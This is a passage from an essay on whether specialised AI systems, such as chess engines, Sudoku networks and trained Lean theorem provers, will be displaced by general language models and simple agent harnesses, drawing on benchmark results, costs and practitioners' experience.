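The program fills in a digit, continues, and goes back if it gets stuck. It can be slow on the hardest puzzles, but filling the cell with the fewest possible digits first usually fixes this. It needs no training and solves every valid puzzle given enough time, whereas the best network fails on about 1 in 60.

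On ARC-AGI-2, the remaining argument for specialised systems was their lower cost. ARC Prize reported at the end of 2025 that the winner of its contest for low-cost systems scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. The specialised system therefore cost about $0.83 per solved task and the general model $5.85. The contest rules require low costs, with a limit of $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

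Even under strict limits, some contestants now start from a general model. ARC Prize describes an ARC-AGI-3 entry that runs Gemma, a general model with 31 billion weights, in a specialised harness with hand-written rules. One rule makes the system prefer to click on small, unusually coloured shapes that look like buttons.

### What these domains have in common

Training data for chess and Sudoku is easy to produce. A chess program can play itself millions of times, and a few lines of code can turn one Sudoku into many others by swapping digits or rows. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) studies networks trained on 1,000 such variations of each puzzle. The input is also narrow, always 81 cells in Sudoku and 64 squares in chess, so a small network doesn't have to learn about anything else. A limit on time or money often rules out a large model, as in a chess game played against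 the clock.

ARC-AGI only partly fits this description. Its tasks all use grids, a narrow format, but each task has its own rule, and general models now far outperform purpose-built systems on them.

Theorem proving resembles chess in that Lean can check large numbers of attempts with little computation. But a theorem can involve any definition in mathematics, including one written yesterday, and a solver benefits from training on a wide range of text. The success of chess engines is therefore weak evidence that trained provers will last. Routine code verification, where a small prover is most likely to reach its break-even volume, is closer to chess.

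### Whether trained provers fall out of use

The prediction that trained provers will fall out of use is best supported when it comes to record results in mathematics. The provers' scores no longer stand out, and Google DeepMind has since used AlphaProof as an optional tool for a general model.

The Galois engineer's experience suggests another reason for the decline of purpose-built systems. In what he admits was an unsystematic test, he tried fine-tuned provers from a couple of recent papers, and none helped. They could only prove individual theorems, while his work also involved choosing concepts, expressing them in Lean, breaking theorems into lemmas and finding out why Lean had rejected something. Claude Code could attempt all of these. He expects the bitter lesson to apply to formal methods, the field that studies how to prove software correct, and much of the field's "clever, careful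 work" to become obsolete.

Several companies are still investing in specialised provers. Ganguly and colleagues cite Mistral's report that Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean, scored 100% on miniF2F. Harmonic reports that Aristotle resolved 183 of the 189 tasks in VERINA, and Logical Intelligence reports 100% on the same benchmark. These scores roughly match those of the best general models, so they show that specialisation still works, but not that it is necessary. The companies may be competing on cost or speed rather than scores.

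Bhaskar and colleagues suggest a third possibility, in which a specialised network remains in use as part of a larger system. They propose connecting language models to expert networks in robotics and computer use as well as games. This seems most promising where an existing expert network is much better than any general model, and that is no longer clearly the case in theorem proving.

### Whether harnesses become simpler

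For a fixed set of problems, harnesses will probably become simpler. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect their full agent's advantage to shrink as models improve, and the history of ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with this. Similarly, in optimisation and physical science, Gusev and Bernal Neira succeeded with groups of off-the-shelf coding agents following a very simple procedure where research tools they had built themselves had not, though the newer models may account for much of the difference.

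The hardest problems can still lead to more complex harnesses, because people use better models to attempt things that were previously out of reach. A harness that runs ten thousand agents is not a simple loop, but it can be large without containing much human knowledge of mathematics, and adding more copies of a model is the kind of scaling that Sutton recommends. The number of agents may therefore keep growing while the number of hand-written rules falls. Gusev and Bernal Neira don't think their simple procedure is the best one, and they expect better methods to produce more results.

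### Whether models replace symbolic tools

There is a good deal of evidence that language models make people use exact tools such as Lean more, and little evidence that they will replace these tools. The Galois engineer, who expects much else to become obsolete, thinks the ideas of formal methods will remain essential, because AI systems need many of the same tools as people to break up, analyse and debug proofs. Exact programs are also useful for training and testing models. Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to remove bad moves from Queen's training material, and Epoch AI used it to determine the right answers to its puzzles.

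Models may write more of such tools themselves. As with Tycho's simulators and the Sudoku program above, a model can write an exact program for its task and then rely on the results. Having a model write a proof checker is riskier, because a model that misunderstands a problem may write the same mistake into the checker. People trust Lean's kernel largely because it doesn't depend on the system whose proofs it checks.
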